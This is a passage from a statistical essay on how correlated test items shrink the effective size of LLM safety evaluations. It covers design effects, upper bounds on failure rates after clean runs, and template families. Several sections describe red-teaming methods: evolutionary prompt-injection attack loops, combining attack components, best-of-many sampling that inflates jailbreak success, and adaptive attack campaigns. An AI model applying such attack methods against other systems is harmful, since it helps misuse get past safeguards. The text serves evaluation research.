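The paper also gives intervals that avoid the problem by treating each rule's accuracy as one observation. For the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, the interval runs from 72.0 to 79.7 percent, which corresponds to about 475 independent questions. Across models, these intervals are 3.2 times as wide as the uncorrected ones, which implies a design effect of about 10, a rho of about 0.22 and an effective count of about 500. The published count of 130 is therefore probably too low by a factor of nearly four. The finding that the leading models are too close to separate still holds because it comes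 from tests that compare rule averages.

### Why measured corrections differ

*Who Gets Named* groups answers into families by prompt, with 20 answers per prompt, five from each of four models. The correlation within a family (rho) was 0.258 for whether an answer named an individual. The design effect is therefore 1 + 19 × 0.258, or 5.90, so the 2,400 answers are equivalent to 407 independent ones. For whether an answer named someone on a fixed list of professionals, rho was 0.266 and the effective count was 396.

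Rho differs widely between the markets behind these averages. The design effects for separate markets imply a rho of 0.07 for Poland and 0.41 for the Baltic states. The estimate also depends on how the analyst handles known differences between groups of prompts. In the study's comparison of English and Lithuanian prompts about Vilnius, pooling the two languages gave a design effect of 5.35, while estimating the correlation within each language gave 3.83. The pooled figure is too high for that comparison because pooling treats the difference between the languages, which is the effect under study, as random variation between prompts.

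In the Arena analysis in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, clustering left the standard errors practically unchanged. For any one pair of models, more than 99.9 percent of prompts had a single vote. A prompt with one vote is a family of one, which has a design effect of 1 whatever the value of rho, so the result can't be used to estimate how closely two votes on the same prompt would agree.

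*GYROval*, the benchmark of cultural values, produced large groups of nearly identical answers. Its developers ran each of 225 scenarios 30 or 50 times on each of 20 models, with the sampling temperature set to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely answer almost every time. The correlation between repeated answers ranged from 0.748 to 1.000, with a median of 0.985. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but these were equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent answers, so the repeats added little to the 225 scenarios.

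| Members of one family | Family size | Rho | Effective share of nominal count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes on one prompt | 1 | Not measurable | 100% |
| Four models' answers to one naming prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 17% |
| Questions from one maintenance rule | About 44 | About 0.22 (published as 0.90) | About 10% (published as 2.5%) |
| Repeated answers to one cultural scenario | 30 or 50 | 0.75 to 1.00 | 2 to 4% |

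Most of the spread comes from family size and from how much the members share. The maintenance questions and the naming answers have similar correlations, but the maintenance families are twice as large, so their effective size is a smaller share of their nominal count. A design effect taken from another study depends on that study's family size, so it is safer to reuse rho, provided that family members are related in the same way in both studies.

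### Inferring rho from shared components

When a program has generated a large set of attacks, an evaluator may prefer to work out their correlations from how the program built them. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, does this in its public ranking of how well models resist misuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find one attack that works reliably. Each candidate attack combines several components from a shared set. Ten successful candidates that vary one idea slightly reveal less weakness than ten unrelated ones, so the cost estimate has to discount near-duplicates.

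The method first removes any component that every candidate contains. The similarity of two candidates is then their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two candidates with four components each, two of them in common, have an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33. The overlaps fill a matrix R, and each candidate gets a weight w, the probability that it would pass both a quick screening and a longer confirmation test. Two effective counts follow:

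N_ind = (Σw)² / Σw² and N_eff = (Σw)² / (wᵀRw).

N_ind treats all candidates as unrelated and adjusts only for unequal weights. N_eff has the same quadratic form as the variance count. The redundancy factor is N_ind divided by N_eff, and it multiplies the estimated cost. For ten equally successful candidates with an overlap of 0.33 between every pair, N_ind is 10 and N_eff is 2.5, so the estimated cost is four times as high as for ten unrelated candidates. Candidates that always fail have a weight of zero, so adding thousands of them changes neither count.

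This approach needs no estimate of rho, but it assumes that overlap measures how closely outcomes agree. The appendix that sets out the method does not check the overlaps against outcomes, and its sensitivity analysis varies the screening and confirmation settings but not the similarity measure. The choice of measure can change the result. If every component contributed equally and independently to success, two candidates with half their components in common would have a correlation of 0.5, not 0.33, and the ten candidates above would have a redundancy factor of 5.5. If one component almost entirely determined success, two candidates that shared only that component would nearly always succeed or fail together, despite their low overlap.

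Timm and colleagues ran their candidates on many requests, so results like theirs could be used to test directly whether candidates that overlap more also have more correlated outcomes. An analyst could group pairs of candidates by overlap and measure the correlation of their outcomes in each group. If correlation rose with overlap, the analyst could replace each pair's overlap with the correlation measured for its group.

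### Whether similar prompts have similar outcomes

Research on ordinary benchmarks suggests that text similarity is a weak guide to how correlated two items are. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) measured how often each of 66 models had the same outcome on both prompts in a pair, minus the agreement expected from the prompts' difficulty. It then correlated this excess agreement with the similarity of the prompts' embeddings, the numerical representations that software uses to compare meaning. The correlations were mostly low, and many were close to zero.

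*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) found that models' performance was correlated across prompts, but usually not because the prompts were similar in meaning. Similarity of meaning was significantly related to similarity of performance only for CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles, where prompts about the economy or global warming tended to have similar results. Elsewhere, some prompts had similar results because the model could not do the mathematics they required, even though they could be about entirely different subjects.

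Both studies mainly compared separately written questions, which are less alike than prompts from one template. Paraphrases of the same question are more alike, and their outcomes agree more, though not perfectly. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models up to five paraphrases of each question and found that the number of distinct answers kept rising as it added more paraphrases.

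A robustness test in *DiagnosticIQ* provides enough data to calculate the correlation between a question and an altered copy of it. A harder version of the benchmark changes the wording and the order of the options. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 58.7 percent of the original questions correctly and 59.9 percent of the altered ones, and it got both versions right in 48.0 percent of cases. If the outcomes were independent, it would have gotten both right in 35.1 percent of cases, so the correlation is about 0.53. The same calculation gives 0.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.35 for a small model in IBM's Granite family.

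A question and its altered copy are thus more alike than two different questions from the same rule, whose correlation is about 0.22. This is the order expected from their pedigree, although the two figures come from different versions of the benchmark. Lineage seems useful for deciding which pairs of items to treat as related and which are most closely related, but outcomes are still needed to measure how strong each kind of relationship is. An evaluator who has recorded every item's parent can average the products of deviations separately for pairs of siblings, cousins and unrelated items, then divide each average by p(1 − p) to get the correlation.

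### The trouble with ten families

The developer's rho of 0.32 was estimated from 500 results, but these came from only ten templates. A standard 95 percent interval for the intraclass correlation runs from 0.18 to 0.62, so the effective count could be anywhere from 52 down to 16. This range is too narrow, because the method assumes that the templates' failure rates follow a normal distribution, but one template failed 56 percent of the time and five never did. Without that template, the estimate of rho would be 0.11.

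More prompts per template would help very little. Even if the developer ran enough to know each template's failure rate exactly, with ten templates the interval for the variance between templates would still run from about half the estimate to 3.3 times the estimate. With 50 templates it would run from 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate, and with 100 from 0.8 to 1.3 times.

For the same number of runs, many small families give a more precise estimate of rho than a few large ones. At a true rho of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.10 with ten templates of 50 prompts and about 0.05 with a hundred templates of five prompts, by the usual large-sample approximation. Each family needs at least two items, since a family of one contains no pairs.

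Having only a few families also makes clustered standard errors too small. The formula measures each template's distance from the average of the ten, which is pulled towards the templates the developer happened to write, so the distances are a little shorter than they would be from the true failure rate. With ten equal templates, the estimated variance is on average a tenth too low. Correcting for this raises the developer's standard error from 5.3 to 5.6 points.

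The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because it is right only when the standard error is known exactly. With ten families, the multiplier should be 2.26, from the t distribution. Together, the two corrections widen the margin of error from 10.4 to 12.7 points. According to *GYROval*, without such corrections, a test with 11 to 20 clusters that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time does so 8 to 12 percent of the time.

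### Families that miss the source of correlation

All these estimates assume that the evaluator has grouped the items correctly. Suppose the developer had put the same 50 requests into each of the ten templates. Every prompt would then belong to two families, one sharing its template and one sharing its request. If templates account for 30 percent of the variance in outcomes and requests for 10 percent, the effective count is about 30. An analyst who grouped the prompts only by request would estimate a rho of about 0.07 and report an effective count of about 300.

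The analyst would have no warning, because each request appears once in every template. The templates' effects are the same for all requests and cancel when the analyst compares requests. Repeating the calculation with the prompts grouped by template would reveal the problem.

In *Who Gets Named*, the effective count depends heavily on how answers are grouped. The study grouped them by prompt, but many prompts were closely related, such as two ways of asking for the best estate agent in the same city. The 120 prompts covered twelve combinations of market and profession, and the share of answers that named someone ranged from 1.5 percent for Baltic insurance brokers to 55.8 percent for Baltic estate agents. If we treat the twelve combinations as a sample from a larger pool, the published rates imply an effective count of about 67 instead of 407. If those twelve are the whole pool, the differences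 between them add no sampling error, and 407 is too low.

The Arena result is similarly limited, because the test covered only correlation among votes on the same prompt, not among votes by the same person or on closely related prompts. Calculations in the same paper show that even a very small correlation could matter. Detecting a preference of 55 to 45 percent requires 1,051 independent votes, but if every pair of votes had a correlation of 0.001, the effective count could never exceed 1,000, however many votes were collected.

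An evaluator can guard against this by recording everything items have in common, including the template, the request, the language and the person or program that wrote them. The evaluator can then compute the clustered error for each grouping. A grouping that gives a much larger error should be examined if its groups are a sample from a wider pool rather than the whole pool.

### A new rho for each model

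Rho is a property of a set of items and a model together. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gave models several paraphrases of each question. For GPT-OSS 20B, two paraphrases got different answers 4 percent of the time, and for GPT-3.5, 35 percent of the time. Some of that gap reflects accuracy, which was 93 percent on the paraphrases for the first model and 43 percent for the second. The formula for two related items,

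chance of different outcomes = 2p(1 − p)(1 − rho),

allows for this, with p as the accuracy. It puts rho at 0.7 or higher for GPT-OSS 20B and 0.3 or higher for GPT-3.5. These are lower limits because two different answers can both be wrong, in which case the outcomes match.

Models also differ in how strongly their judgments correlate when they repeat a task with the same wording. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark, rho ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The correlation had no apparent relation to the model's size or family, or to whether it reasoned before answering, so an evaluator could not have predicted it from a description of the model.

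The rho of 0.258 in *Who Gets Named* was measured across several models. Each answer shares its prompt with 19 others, 15 of which came from other models. Answers to the same prompt probably agree more closely when they come from the same model. If so, repeating the study with a single model would give a higher rho.

Safety training can change rho as well as the failure rate. Suppose the developer trains the next version of the model to resist the story template, and that template's 28 failures fall to zero while nothing else changes. The failure rate drops from 10 to 4.4 percent and the estimate of rho from 0.32 to 0.11, so the effective count of the same 500 prompts rises from 30 to 79. The developer can use the old rho to decide how many templates the next evaluation needs, but should calculate the published count from the new results.

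## What a run with no failures shows when items are correlated

Suppose the developer's next model passes all 500 prompts. Its observed failure rate is zero, and so is the clustered standard error, because no result differs from the average. The model may still fail on other prompts. If the prompts were independent, a model that fails on one prompt in 200 would pass all 500 about 8 percent of the time.

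Claims that a serious kind of failure is rare often rest on a clean run, an evaluation with no observed failures. Readers need an upper bound on the failure rate from such a run. The effective count of 31.8 gives the right standard error for the developer's prompts, but after a clean run it can imply an upper bound about ten times too high.

### Zero failures in independent trials

If the prompts are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability is exactly 5 percent. Solving for p gives

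upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 0.60 percent for 500 prompts. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) derives the bound from the standard one-sided binomial test, which would reject every failure rate above it. A two-sided interval would use 0.025 instead of 0.05 and reach 0.74 percent.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a side effect never appeared in a trial. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of a reaction is still compatible with a rate of one in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in medical journals back to 1975.

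Kaur calculates how often a model with a known failure rate would pass every prompt, which Kaur calls false certification. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts all pass | Chance that 2,100 prompts all pass | Prompts needed to keep the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
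| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common failures and far too small for rare ones. Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that has one failure, as evidence on whether a model's failure rate is p or half of p. With 520 prompts and a p of 1 percent, a clean run multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. A run with one failure also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a 1 percent rate would produce about five failures on average.

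When p is 1 in 100,000, a run with no failures barely changes the odds that the higher rate is the true one, while a single failure doubles them. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve those odds.

### Four more bounds for the same 500 prompts

Kaur's figures assume approximately independent prompts. The developer has ten templates of 50 prompts each, and rho was about 0.3 for the previous model. If rho is still 0.3, the effective count is 31.8, and the exact formula with that count gives an upper bound of 9.0 percent, fifteen times the bound for independent prompts.

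The bound can also come directly from a model of how the prompts in a template are related. If the ten templates are independent, the chance of a clean run is the chance that all 50 prompts in one template pass, raised to the tenth power. A clean run therefore has a 5 percent chance when each template has a 0.741 chance of passing all its prompts. For each model below, the bound is the failure rate that gives a template this 0.741 chance.

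The beta-binomial model gives every template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Prompts from the template then fail independently at that rate. *When More Sampling Hurts* gives the parameters that match a chosen p and rho,

α = p(1 − rho)/rho and β = (1 − p)(1 − rho)/rho,

and the chance that m prompts from one template all pass, which is B(α, β + m) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function.

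The same result can be built up one prompt at a time. After j prompts from a template have passed, the next one fails with probability

p / [1 + j × rho/(1 − rho)].

With a rho of 0.3, the first prompt from a template fails with probability p, the second with probability 0.7p if the first passed, and the fiftieth with probability p/22 if the other 49 passed. Each pass makes it more likely that the model resists the template, so later prompts are weaker tests. The fifty probabilities add up to 7.8p, so ten templates test the model about as severely as 78 independent prompts. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on p of 3/78, or 3.8 percent, and the exact calculation gives 3.83 percent.

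A second model has the same rho for a different reason. Each template has a 30 percent chance of producing 50 exact copies, which all pass or all fail together. Otherwise its 50 prompts are independent. A template then stays clean with probability

0.3(1 − p) + 0.7(1 − p)^50,

which equals 0.741 when p is 0.91 percent. On average, seven templates supply 50 independent prompts each and three supply only one, for a total of 353, so the bound is not much worse than for 500.

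In the copying model that gave rho = a², with a = 0.55, a template stays clean if its own outcome is a pass and no prompt that draws afresh fails, which has probability (1 − p)[1 − (1 − a)p]^50. A template whose own outcome is a failure could also stay clean, but only if all 50 prompts drew afresh, and the chance of that is negligible. The upper bound on p is 1.3 percent.

| Assumption | Chance of a clean run if p is 1% | Upper bound on p | Independent prompts with the same bound |
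|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 prompts independent | 0.7% | 0.60% | 500 |
| Each template all copies or all independent | 3.8% | 0.91% | 329 |
| Prompts keep the template's outcome with probability 0.55 | 9.4% | 1.3% | 235 |
| Beta-binomial | 46% | 3.8% | 77 |
| Effective count in the exact formula | 73% | 9.0% | 31.8 |

The three models of correlated prompts have the same rho, standard error and variance count (31.8), but a run with no failures is equivalent to 329 independent prompts under one model and 77 under another.

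### Pairs and larger groups

The variance of a failure rate depends only on how often single prompts fail and how often pairs fail together, but the chance of a run with no failures also depends on how often larger groups fail together. The chance of at least one failure is the sum of the probabilities that each prompt fails, minus the sum of the probabilities that both prompts in each pair fail, plus the sum of the probabilities that all prompts in each group of three fail, and so on with alternating signs up to all 500 prompts. The failure rate and the pairwise correlation rho determine the first two sums but not the rest.

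Banks have the same problem with loans that may default together. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) treats borrowers as sharing a random default rate. The chance that k particular borrowers all default is then the average of the kth power of that rate. For the developer's templates, the variance uses the first and second powers of a template's failure rate, while the chance that 50 prompts all pass uses every power up to the fiftieth.

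If each template has its own failure rate, a rho of 0.3 allows upper bounds on the overall failure rate from 0.85 to 9.5 percent. The highest bound occurs when the model is immune to some templates and equally vulnerable to all the others. At an overall failure rate of 9.5 percent, the model would be vulnerable to about 26 percent of templates, and each of those would succeed on 37 percent of its prompts. All ten of the developer's templates would be immune ones 5 percent of the time, and running more prompts from them would never reveal the vulnerability. The lowest bound occurs when a tiny share of templates always work and all the rest have the same low failure rate.

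Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, found a similar spread for a portfolio of 100 loans, each with a 1.7 percent chance of default and a correlation of one sixth between every pair. They calculated the number of defaults that the portfolio would exceed at most 1 percent of the time. This number was 29 under a beta-binomial model, but ranged from 2 to 55 under other models with the same default rate and correlation.

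### Rho after a clean run

The developer took rho from the previous model because a run with no failures contains no information about it. Every deviation from the mean is zero in such a run, so the usual estimate of rho is zero divided by zero.

Under the US *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017), analysts normally put the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula. When a survey finds no events, the standards treat the effective size as undefined. Analysts must then use the nominal size, and an official must review the estimate before publication. For the developer, the nominal size gives 0.60 percent, the most optimistic figure in the table, so the review would be essential.

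Medical researchers have instead tried several values of rho. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017) followed 2,424 children who received 10,249 treatments in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*. Parents reported no harm from the varnish in 8,548 follow-up contacts. The researchers applied the rule of three with a design effect and obtained upper bounds on the rate of harm of 0.035 percent for a rho of 0, 0.092 percent for 0.5 and 0.148 percent for 1. Because each child received only about four treatments, even a rho of 1 raised the bound only about fourfold. It would raise the bound more than fortyfold for the developer's templates of 50.

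That extreme case gives a bound that holds even when rho is unknown. Whatever the correlation, 50 prompts from one template cannot all pass more often than a single prompt from it does. The chance of a clean run over ten independent templates is therefore at most (1 − p)^10, and the upper bound on p is 26 percent. An evaluator who wants this guarantee can treat Kaur's sample sizes as numbers of templates. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent would take 299 templates, with any number of prompts in each.

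A variance count can be misleading when a run has no failures. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of AI agents, one outcome never occurred in any of nine groups of trials. The paper first treated the nine groups as nine trials, which gave an upper bound of 29.9 percent by a standard approximation. It then raised its conservative bound to 41.7 percent because the groups were unequal in size, which made the variance count only 5.36 at a rho of 1. But if a group's trials always share an outcome, and large groups are no more vulnerable than small ones, the probability that the outcome occurs in none of the nine groups is (1 − p)^9 whatever their sizes, where p is the probability that it occurs in a given group, so the original count of nine was the right one for a run with no failures.

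These bounds treat the templates as a sample from a larger pool. If the developer's ten templates are the whole pool, 0.60 percent is a safe bound despite the correlation. This is because, for a given average failure rate over the ten templates, a run with no failures is most likely when all ten have the same rate, and the prompts then behave like 500 independent ones.

### Choosing a model from earlier failures

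Results from the previous model can help the developer choose among the bounds. That model failed 28, 11, 6, 3 and 2 times on five templates and never on the other five. A beta-binomial distribution with a failure rate of 10 percent and a rho of 0.3 predicts about 4.5 templates without failures, close to the five observed.

The other statistical models fit badly. If templates were either copies or independent, each would produce 0, 50 or roughly five failures, and 28 would be almost impossible. If some templates were immune and the rest equally vulnerable, each vulnerable one would produce about 18 failures, so totals of 2 and 3 would be very unlikely. The copying model accounts for the template with 28 failures, but it predicts only about one template with no failures. The 3.8 percent bound is therefore the most plausible of those above for the developer, provided the new model's failures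 follow a similar pattern.

A rho measured on frequent, mild failures may not hold for rare, severe ones, because safety training can remove the common failures and leave a few unusual ones. De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel (2026), in *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk*, study an extreme version of this problem in finance. They construct portfolios in which a fitted model correctly describes how losses are related, except when all the losses are at their largest. Small departures of this kind can make the worst plausible loss as large as the whole portfolio, even when each loan's chance of default is known.

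### Kaur's advice on the exact formula

The developer's example supports Kaur's advice not to put the effective count into an exact binomial formula. The fractional count is only a minor part of the problem, because rounding 31.8 up to 32 lowers the bound from 9.0 to 8.9 percent, while the beta-binomial bound is 3.8 percent.

Kaur also states that clustering always raises the chance of a clean run. This is true whenever each family has its own failure rate and its items are otherwise independent. In the table, correlation raises the chance of a clean run at a 1 percent failure rate from 0.7 percent to between 3.8 and 46 percent. The nominal bound of 0.60 percent is thus too low in every model of correlated prompts. (Contrived exceptions exist. If exactly one of three prompts fails half the time, and all three fail the other half, the outcomes are positively correlated but there is never a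 clean run.)

Kaur suggests two methods for calculating a bound that allows for correlation. Generalized estimating equations don't work after a run with no failures, because they estimate correlation from variation in the outcomes, and there is none. The beta-binomial model works if the evaluator supplies a value for the correlation, rho, and Kaur's reporting template allows an upper limit on rho in place of an estimate.

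Some evidence from language models favours the beta-binomial over the plain binomial. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* compared the two on repeated judgments by AI graders. The binomial model's 95 percent intervals for one error rate missed the value based on human labels in all 42 settings. On the main set of items, the beta-binomial intervals for that error rate and for the share of correct answers had 90 percent coverage. Those data contained many errors of both kinds, so they don't test the beta-binomial on runs with no failures.

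The plug-in figure of 9.0 percent is still useful as a warning. A reader who sees a claim of 0.6 percent from 500 prompts in ten templates can calculate it in a minute and ask for a proper analysis. With large families of equal size, the plug-in figure is close to the highest bound that the correlation allows, 9.5 percent, but it is not a guarantee because it is slightly lower.

The plug-in bound can also be far too high. In the lopsided evaluation, with 410 prompts from one template and ten from each of nine others, the effective count is 4.9 and the plug-in bound is 46 percent. The beta-binomial bound is 5.7 percent, and no distribution of template failure rates with a rho of 0.3 gives a bound above 9.6 percent. The large template dominates the variance, which lowers the effective count, but the ten prompts from each small template are still nearly a full test of whether the model is vulnerable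 to that template.

The choice of model matters much less with many small families. If the developer had written 100 templates with five prompts each, the possible upper bounds at a rho of 0.3 would range only from 0.79 to 1.08 percent. The plug-in bound would be 1.3 percent, above that whole range. Anyone who expects no failures and plans to publish a bound from the run has a strong reason to choose this design.

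### Confidence that falls as clean tests accumulate

Even the bound that needs no rho assumes that templates are independent of one another. Engineers who assess safety software have studied what happens when they doubt the independence of all their tests. In the model that Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use, each test depends on the one before it. Software with failure probability x passes n tests in a row with probability

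(1 − x)[1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1),

where λ is the chance that one failure follows another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 0.9 and failures are rare, 500 clean tests are worth about 51 independent ones, although the variance count is only about 27. If λ is 1, the formula gives 1 − x for any n, so further tests add nothing.

Salako and Zhao apply the model to a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which engineers used for part of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. They imagine assessors who think there is a 5 percent chance that the tests are positively correlated. If the assessors ignored this doubt, their confidence that the software met the target would approach certainty as tests without failures accumulated. When they account for it, the lowest confidence consistent with their beliefs rises at first but then falls towards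 zero.

The fall occurs because an extremely long clean run is improbable if the tests are independent and the failure rate is almost anything above zero. It remains probable if the tests always share an outcome, even when the software misses its target. A longer run is therefore stronger evidence that the tests share an outcome. According to Salako and Zhao's preliminary results, this matters much less if assessors give some probability to the software having no faults, which few evaluators would do for a language model.

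Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that a run with a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence than a run with none. An isolated failure among many passes shows that the tests do not all share one outcome. Salako and Zhao suggest that poor software might pass every test because the tests are too easy or because the procedure that checks the results misses failures.

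## Selected attacks and causes shared by every item

The calculations so far assume that the items weren't chosen for their past success and that nothing affects all of them at once. Both assumptions come from the ideal population, in which every gene copy is a separate random draw. But automated red-teaming selects its attacks deliberately, and a single grader often scores every item.

### Attacks bred from earlier successes

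Many attack programs imitate natural selection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model writes ten attack prompts per round and a scoring rule rates how much each one makes the target leak. The program keeps the five best, rewrites them, and adds strategies it has seldom or never tried. After many rounds, most of the attacks in the resulting collection can descend from a few early successes.

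The usual formula for effective size uses the variance in offspring numbers in one generation. Robertson (1961), in *Inbreeding in artificial selection programmes*, showed that one generation's variance is not enough when success is partly inherited. A breeder who keeps the best performers will take more animals from some families than from others. Those animals pass on part of their family's advantage, so the breeder is also more likely to choose their offspring. Even a gene that has no effect on performance becomes more common if it starts in a good family. If selection raises the gene's frequency by one unit in the first generation, it adds half a unit in the second and a quarter in the third, approaching a total of two. Variance grows with the square of the change, so the extra variance approaches four times its first-generation value.

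The geneticist William Hill, in *Impact of selection on effective population size*, gives the resulting formula as

N_e = N / (1 + 4i²t).

Here i is the intensity of selection, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen animals exceed the average, and t is the correlation between siblings in the selected trait. A one-generation calculation would use i²t instead of 4i²t. If a breeder keeps the best fifth, i is 1.4. With 100 parents and a t of 0.25, the one-generation effective size is then 67 and the long-run effective size is 34.

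Robertson had data from two lines of fruit flies, each with ten families, in which a colleague bred from the best 10 of 100 flies of each sex. The effective numbers of families were 4 and 5, compared with a predicted 3.9. William Hill later found in simulations that the formula overstates the effect. Naomi Wray and Robin Thompson explained in 1990 that this happens because selection improves the competitors too, so offspring keep less than half of their parents' advantage. *A quantitative genetic model of background selection in humans*, which builds on Robertson's idea, cautions that no single rescaled effective size fully summarises this kind of selection in all circumstances.

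An evaluator with a complete lineage record can count how many attacks descend from each seed and doesn't need Robertson's formula. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, bred prompts from 50 seeds under five sets of rules, with ten runs of 2,000 evaluations per set. The 50 highest-scoring prompts became more alike in meaning under every set. Under one set, 34 of the 70 ungrouped prompts in the top score band came from the same seed topic. The 70 prompts covered seven topics, but their order-2 Hill number is at most 3.6. Under another set, which grouped prompts differently before choosing parents, 21 high-scoring groups covered 20 topics. How far selection narrows a library therefore depends on how the program picks parents.

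### A failure rate that selection raises

Selection also changes the measured failure rate, even when the target model stays the same. Suppose a team tries one prompt from each of many new templates against a model with a failure rate of 10 percent and a rho of 0.3. About 10 percent of the prompts succeed. The team keeps the templates that worked and writes one new prompt from each, and 37 percent of these succeed. It then writes a third prompt from each template that worked both times, and under the beta-binomial model 52 percent of these succeed.

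An effective count cannot correct for this selection. The formula p(1 − p) / V describes how far an observed rate would scatter around its own average, which is 52 percent in the third round. More prompts of the same kind would only measure that 52 percent more precisely. To estimate the rate for the whole pool, the team needs the results of its first round, including the failed attacks, or a fresh random sample. The higher rate can still be useful, since real attackers also keep what works, but it applies only to the selected attacks.

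Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found published comparisons that mix such quantities (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). In one, a new attack method had a success rate of 89 percent and an established method 31 percent. But the new method drew 392 responses to each harmful request and scored the most promising one, while the established method drew only one. If a request has a 1 percent chance of success on each try, the chance that at least one of 392 independent tries succeeds is 98 percent.

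They measured the effect of repeated tries on two Llama 2 chat models. With one response per request, about 20 percent of requests succeeded under most sampling settings. When they counted a request as successful if any of 49 responses succeeded, the rate was much higher, and it rose as they made the sampling more random. In another test, they sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller model 50 times each and succeeded on 83 percent of them. The best of 17 elaborate attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88 percent with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different graders, so the gap is only approximate, but much of that method's success may have come from trying repeatedly.

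### A campaign as one trial

In an adaptive campaign, each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. Kaur therefore argues that the whole campaign is one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge carried over.

The difference is large when none of the hundred probes succeeds. If the probes were independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that a probe succeeds would be 3 percent. If the whole campaign counts as a single trial, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that another such campaign would succeed is 95 percent.

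One failed campaign can nevertheless be strong evidence of safety. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model's risk is elevated and that it is acceptable, and measures evidence in bits. One bit halves or doubles the odds between them. If a campaign would succeed with probability q₁ against a model with elevated risk and q₀ against an acceptable one, a failed campaign is worth

|log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]| bits.

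| Test that finds no harm | q₁ | q₀ | Evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.38 |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 |

The single campaign in the second row lowers the odds of elevated risk ninefold, as much as about 4,400 fixed benchmark prompts would. The five campaigns in the last row together provide less evidence than that one because they would succeed almost as often against an acceptable model as against one with elevated risk. If q₁ and q₀ were equal, a failed campaign would provide no evidence, even if both were 90 percent.

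These probabilities are illustrations, not measurements. To estimate q₁, a developer has to run the campaign against a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

The hundred probes still matter under Kaur's rule, because a longer campaign usually has a higher q₁. But the rule may overcount repeated campaigns. Five campaigns by one team can share habits and blind spots, and if they do, they form a family of their own.

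### The ceiling on the effective count

Suppose that every pair of items has a correlation of at least r₀, including pairs from different families. The effective count is the reciprocal of wᵀRw, the weighted average of all the entries in the correlation matrix. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are at least r₀. With nonnegative weights that sum to one, the average is therefore at least r₀, so

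n_e ≤ 1 / r₀.

A correlation too small to notice in any pair of prompts can set a low ceiling. If r₀ is 0.02, no evaluation can count as more than 50 independent items. The developer's 500 prompts form 225,000 ordered pairs from different templates. If each of these has a correlation of 0.02 instead of zero, the average entry rises from 0.0314 to 0.0494 and the effective count falls from 31.8 to 20.2. Writing more templates, which was the best remedy for correlation within families, soon stops helping:

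| Templates, with 50 prompts each | Count if templates are independent | Count if r₀ is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.8 | 20.2 |
| 100 | 318 | 43.6 |
| 1,000 | 3,185 | 49.3 |

At a failure rate of 10 percent, the standard error can never fall below 4.2 points.

One evaluation can't measure r₀, because estimates of rho come from differences between templates, and a cause that raises or lowers every template's failure rate equally leaves those differences unchanged. An analyst with the developer's data would estimate a rho of about 0.29 and report an effective count of about 33 instead of the correct 20. Measuring r₀ would take many replicates, like Buri's bottles.

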